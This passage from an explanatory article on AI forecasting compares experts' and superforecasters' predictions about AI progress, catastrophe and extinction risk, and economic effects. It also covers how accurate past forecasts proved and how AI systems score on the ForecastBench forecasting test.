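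| Share expecting AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The ten-point scale comes from the writer Nate Silver. A technology of the decade, such as the credit card, scores 7, and a technology of the century, such as electricity, scores 8. Agriculture scores 9 and the rise of humans scores 10. Over nine months, the gap between experts and superforecasters on this scale fell from 0.36 points to 0.17. The comparison covers only people who answered both times, so the change was not caused by people leaving the panel. Individual answers changed much more than the averages did. Of all participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

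FRI defined general AI as a system that can outperform a top-tenth professional at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The experts were again forecasting a vote, in this case whether more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance, with 2050 as the median date if it happens. Together, those answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so the experts' overall median date is several years later.

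The XPT's superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than its AI experts did. The new question uses a different definition and a different group of experts, so comparing the two results doesn't show how far anyone's forecasts have moved. The results do make it hard to argue that superforecasters are calm about AI because they expect it to arrive late. But the change is recent. In a survey from November and December 2025, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts still tended to expect more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagreed.

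### Accidents and catastrophes

Superforecasters also gave the higher figure for a major harm event, but fifty deaths would be enough to count as one, while a catastrophe in the XPT's sense would now kill about 800 million people. Panelists most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Both groups thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a 50% chance it will happen by 2035.

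For a catastrophe caused by AI, FRI asked people to assume slow or rapid progress by 2030. These are the experts' medians:

| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%.

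FRI's summary of the survey gives no matching catastrophe figures for superforecasters, so it doesn't show whether the original gap has survived. The harm-event forecasts can't replace those figures, because they fit two explanations. Superforecasters may have come to share the experts' worries, or they may expect accidents to frighten governments into action long before anything kills a tenth of humanity, which is why some panelists thought a catastrophe unlikely. The second explanation fits better with the last row of the earlier table, where superforecasters were more likely than experts to expect AI to be good for the country. But that row isn't conclusive, because someone can be optimistic overall and still fear a small chance of disaster.

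Even the experts' figures are hard to compare with the XPT, where AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that did not depend on a scenario. To estimate an overall risk from LEAP, one can use the disputed 23% and 28% as rough weights for rapid and slow progress, and assume that the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%. This gives an overall risk of between about 4% and 8%. The lower figure may mean that experts have become less worried, or only that FRI asked less worried experts. The XPT's figure came from AI specialists, whom FRI recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, while LEAP's panel includes economists and many policy researchers. LEAP also asked about catastrophe and not extinction, and in the XPT the relative gap between the groups was wider for extinction.

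The two groups were also fairly close in *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, which the Forecasting Research Institute posted in July 2025. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. Like the harm-event question, the paper concerned a more specific danger than everything AI might do to humanity by 2100. Experts and superforecasters may agree more easily when a question specifies how the harm would happen.

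### What capable AI would do to the economy

If the groups now expect similar progress, any remaining disagreement must be about what capable AI will do. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested whether the groups disagree about its effects on the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

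Participants gave their overall forecasts for the US, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average and superforecasters 12.6%. The table shows each group's median forecasts of yearly growth in the late 2040s and of the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, which is now about 62%:

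| Group | Growth, overall | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Labor force share, overall | Labor force share if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet expected growth to stay close to its recent rate of 2.4%. The reason they mentioned most was that new technologies take time to raise productivity. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise it substantially, and economists expected AI to spread unevenly too. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

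These medians are far below the explosive growth that divided the XPT's participants, but the forecasts behind them range widely. For the rapid scenario, superforecasters gave a higher probability than economists did to growth above 10% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of LEAP's tenth survey, from June and July 2026. The median expert in that survey expected advanced economies to grow 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth.

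To find out where the disagreement comes from, Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition, which splits the spread of people's forecasts into parts with different causes. The logic is fairly simple. Let *p*ᵢₛ be the probability that person *i* gives to scenario *s*, and *m*ᵢₛ the outcome she expects if it happens. Her overall forecast should be the average of her scenario forecasts, weighted by her probabilities:

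$$y_i=\sum_s p_{is}\,m_{is}$$

Now compare this with the forecast one would get from the group's average probabilities *p̄*ₛ and average scenario forecasts *m̄*ₛ. The difference has three parts:

$$\sum_s (p_{is}-\bar p_s)\,\bar m_s+\sum_s \bar p_s\,(m_{is}-\bar m_s)+\sum_s (p_{is}-\bar p_s)(m_{is}-\bar m_s)$$

The first sum measures disagreement about how fast AI will progress, and the second measures disagreement about what it will do to the economy. The third matters only for people who differ from the group on both. The part that varies most from person to person contributes most to the overall disagreement.

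Suppose there are only two scenarios, slow and rapid progress, and two economists accept the median forecasts for the 2050 labor force share, which are 59.2% if progress is slow and 55% if it is rapid. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%, their overall forecasts are 58.8% and 57.9%, less than a point apart. Suppose instead that both give rapid progress a 14% chance, but one expects a share of 60% in that scenario and the other expects 45%. Their overall forecasts are 2.1 points apart. The economists' combined forecasts for the rapid scenario ran from about 45% to 65%, counting both the disagreements among them and each economist's own uncertainty, so a difference of that size is plausible.

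Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they hold different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. The finding resembles the result of the 2023 project, where the two sides agreed about AI's abilities in 2100 but not about when it would take over from humans.

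The result may overstate how much of the disagreement is about economic effects, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who agree about 2030 can give different forecasts for the same scenario because they disagree about how much further AI will advance over the following 20 years. The calculation would count that as disagreement about economic effects, though it is partly disagreement about progress. The scenario probabilities also have a weakness, because participants had to say which scenario a panel of experts would choose, much as in the disputed LEAP question.

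### Agreement on policy

Karger suggested in 2024 that experts and superforecasters might agree on policy even if they never agreed on the level of risk. The economic survey provides only weak, indirect evidence about this, because it compares economists' and the public's views on jobs and incomes rather than experts' and superforecasters' views on measures against a catastrophe. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a job guarantee. The public favored both retraining and the broader programs.

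Karger and colleagues note that the best policy depends on how fast AI advances and what it does to the economy, so people who agree only about the first may still want different laws. In LEAP's ninth survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. FRI asked only for a prediction, so these forecasts don't show whether either group would approve of such a restriction.

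## Which group's forecasts deserve more weight

Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, which is the main reason to trust their 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI over the experts' 3%. The main reason to trust the experts is that AI is changing so fast that a record on ordinary political questions may be a poor guide to accuracy about AI. Karger presented both arguments to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 and did not choose between them. He also refused to settle on a figure in between, since the true risk may lie above or below both. Averaging the figures would also require choosing a method, since the ordinary average is 1.7%, while the geometric average, which treats the gap between them as a ratio, is 1.1%.

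Karger advised people to run their calculations with each group's forecasts. They needn't decide which group to trust if the conclusion stays the same, but they should be less sure of it if it changes. The choice of forecasts does change the conclusion of Matt Clancy's study of the returns to science.

Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of extinction from AI. It would remove 1.5 percentage points of risk if the experts are right and 0.19 if the superforecasters are. A government that considers the measure worth its price for a reduction of 0.1 points can adopt it without settling the dispute, but one that requires a full point has to decide which group to believe. Karger's advice doesn't help the second government decide, and Rodriguez objected that people sometimes have to pick a number. One way to pick is to compare how accurate each group's forecasts have been so far.

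### The first resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. Those 38 covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which summarises the accuracy study FRI released that September. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

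Individual participants did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the second rule.

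The groups differed more on AI. This table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened on three standard tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
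| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would make all four together about 65 times as likely on the experts' view of AI as on the superforecasters'. But they all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If they amount to a single surprise, the factor is only about three. The experts were also surprised, but less than the superforecasters were.

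Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Their advantage there may come partly from a general expectation of fast technological change.

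In 2024 Karger had predicted roughly this, expecting "muddled" results in which each group was more accurate on some questions and the experts were perhaps more accurate on AI. He already had some evidence. Experts had expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost about $65 million, and superforecasters had expected $35 million. He thought both figures would prove too low, which would make the experts' forecast closer.

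He also correctly expected accuracy to reveal little about risk. Participants' short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each long-run risk. An overall score that combines questions about hydrogen prices and mathematics tests could hide a link between understanding AI and fearing it. But the participants most and least worried about AI had made similar short-run forecasts, so comparing their accuracy could reveal little.

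### Forecasts made since 2022

More recent forecasts have also tended to be too low. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had predicted, including his own forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel. The table gives some of his comparisons, with the FrontierMath forecasts from Murphy and colleagues:

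| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% (experts) or 50% (public) by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Typically well below 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Typically 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
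| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He has a stake in the result because he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. However, he judges that his own forecasts were also too slow.

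Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent in a survey about 2025 expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and it scored 40.7%. The same respondents were close on two other tests, but 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills and, after a later correction to the result, about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks. So people can forecast AI progress a year ahead fairly well, but they tend to underestimate it when they are wrong.

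Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. LEAP's second survey asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. For 2030, the median expert gave 20.4% and the median superforecaster 20.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. For 2040, the median expert gave 60%. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and two organisations behind the checking software and its library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

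The LEAP question is still open, however, because it resolves only when the Clay Institute accepts a solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute considers the Riemann proof historic but holds that mathematicians must also understand it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). To count by the end of 2030, a solution must appear in a suitable publication by the end of 2028 and then win acceptance quickly. The only earlier prize took seven years. The question could therefore resolve as "no" for 2030, and low forecasts would score better, even though the proof arrived four years before the deadline.

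Some panelists had these rules in mind. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and coauthor of the LEAP paper, gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The medians of about 20% therefore reflect doubts about the prize committee as well as about AI. Since the two groups gave the same answer, we can't tell from this question which group understands AI better.

Shorter-range forecasts also did badly. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Specialists were wrong too. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

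### Whether these errors discredit low estimates of risk

Superforecasters who gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened three years later may be just as wrong to give extinction a 0.38% chance. They erred in the same direction on all four AI outcomes in the XPT, which suggests they misunderstood the technology rather than had bad luck. Their view of the technology also affected their estimates of risk, since the less worried participants expected regulation or limits on data to slow AI down.

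But the superforecasters' low estimates did not depend mainly on slow progress. In the 2023 follow-up project, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and still put the risk near 0.1%. Faster progress by itself would not raise such estimates much. Suppose a superforecaster expects advanced AI in 2060 and thinks each later year carries the same small risk, for a total of 0.38% by 2100. Moving the date to 2040 would increase the number of dangerous years from 40 to 60 and the total risk to about 0.57%, which is still only a fifth of the experts' figure.

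To get close to 3%, she would also have to decide that each of those years is several times as dangerous. Fast progress might persuade her, because it leaves less time to solve alignment or pass laws. But that is a judgment about institutions and how AI systems will behave, and test scores are weak evidence about either. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large change in output or employment by now. The superforecasters' errors are a good reason to distrust their predicted dates for AI progress, but a weaker reason to distrust their estimates of extinction risk.

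### Probabilities too small to test

Neither group has a track record on events as unlikely as extinction. Karger pointed out that most evidence about good forecasting comes from questions where the true probability is between 20% and 80%, and the usual scoring rule, the Brier score, barely penalizes errors far below that range. A forecaster who gives 3% to something that doesn't happen receives a penalty of 0.0009, and one who gives 0.38% receives almost none. Saying 50.1% instead of 50% can add more than 0.0009 to the penalty. An excellent Brier score therefore doesn't show that someone can tell a 3% risk from a 0.38% risk.

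A large number of similar questions would help show which group is more accurate. If 100 independent events each have a 3% chance of happening, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens, compared with 68% if each has a 0.38% chance. Researchers can run this test on rare accidents, but not on human extinction, because there is no series of similar events to count.

The public's median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million after people saw the odds of other rare events. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to one in 15 million. Karger's team then removed the lowest of the odds it had shown, and several people picked the lowest number that remained. They may have had no idea how to judge such odds, or wanted to say that the risk was as low as possible. The experiment gives good reason to doubt the 2% estimate, but it doesn't make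 one in 30 million a credible replacement.

Reference probabilities can also improve a forecast. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was around one in 300,000, she revised her guess to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. In this case the comparison raised her estimate, and death records were available to check it.

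The public's original 2% fell between the experts' and the superforecasters' figures, so both groups may share the public's difficulty with small numbers. If they do, both figures could be far too high, and a decision that makes sense at both 0.38% and 3% might not make sense at the true risk. Karger hoped to learn more from an experiment led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov, which compares ways of asking about rare events whose odds are known. Early results suggested that some ways produce more accurate answers, but only a few hundred people had taken part by 2024.

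### Who agreed to take part

The XPT's experts may not have been typical of their fields. Karger said that some had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously, and that they may have been younger than the people usually called experts. That would tend to raise the group's estimate of the risk. But the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend four months forecasting them, which would lower the estimate. Karger worried less about the second possibility because the XPT's expert figures resembled those in earlier surveys. The resemblance is only partly reassuring, since people who already worry about a risk may be more likely both to study it and to answer surveys about it.

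Selection probably raised the superforecasters' figure as well. Three superforecasters told Karger they didn't want to take part because they thought the risks were negligible and the experts were wrong. Adding three very low answers to a group of 89 would barely move its median, but an unknown number of others may have stayed away for the same reason without telling him. If enough of them did, the true gap between superforecasters and experts is wider than the XPT measured.

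Karger said he would have preferred to invite a sample from a well-defined list of people, as the researcher Katja Grace's group does with authors of computer science papers. That would make it clear whom the experts represent, but it would not show whether their forecasts are right.

### ForecastBench

AI systems that forecast as well as superforecasters could provide a third set of forecasts. FRI tracks AI's progress in forecasting with ForecastBench, a test that uses only questions about the future, so the answers cannot be in any system's training data. A program generates the "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The "market" questions come from websites where people bet on or forecast events.

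FRI compares AI systems with superforecasters and members of the public, whose forecasts it collected in 2024. The systems now answer different questions from the ones those people answered, so FRI adjusts Brier scores (lower is better) for question difficulty. In a simplified example, a system scores 0.15 on questions where a typical forecaster scores 0.20, and a person scores 0.12 on easier questions where a typical forecaster scores 0.14. The person has the better raw score, but the system ranks higher because it beat the typical forecaster by 0.05, compared with 0.02 for the person.

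In 2024, the superforecasters' median ranked first, the public's median second, and every AI system below them. By October 2025, the public had fallen to 22nd. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, where lower is better. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

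It happened somewhat sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above them on market questions. Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, and the institute warns that its comparison grows less reliable as the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts age. It planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

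In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The superforecasters were closer to being right than the experts on this question about AI progress, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of them chose an early date because they thought the test favored AI. They cited its many questions about weather, sports and finance, and the chance that one of the many systems tested would pass by luck.

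Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, raised further objections in *Not So Fast*. In 2024, the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although the original research found that teams do better. Some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are nothing like the problems that governments and companies need help with. AI systems may also be copying market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

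The copying objection applies to people too. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench reliably beat the market price, and that the two closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median. A reader of FRI's October 2025 update complained that it was unfair to compare a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters, which is the opposite of Good Judgment's complaint.

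Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters on the forecasting website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question (Ben Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap was about 20 points a year earlier and is now far too small to be statistically significant. On ordinary short-run questions, the best AI systems and the best people now forecast about equally well.

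### From short-run questions to 2100

AI systems that make forecasts still can't settle the dispute about AI risk. Alexander reports that they underestimate AI progress much as human forecasters do. When FRI tested them about a year earlier, they were also significantly worse at conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a certain party won an election. Forecasting AI risk involves a long series of conditional questions.

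The same difficulty applies to people with good forecasting records. Predicting next year's AI test scores mostly requires knowledge of current models and trends, but predicting extinction by 2100 requires a view of how governments will respond, how quickly businesses will adopt AI and whether alignment will work. Karger compared the problem to explaining economic growth. Economists still disagree about how much the internet contributed to growth over the past 30 years, even though they have the data. AI forecasters face a harder version of that question, with no data from the period they are forecasting.

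Short-run scores can even favor the wrong way of thinking about long-run risk. Always predicting no change beat individual XPT participants, and it would also have correctly predicted humanity's survival every year so far. Its record would look equally good whether the risk of extinction this century were 3%, 0.38% or one in 30 million.
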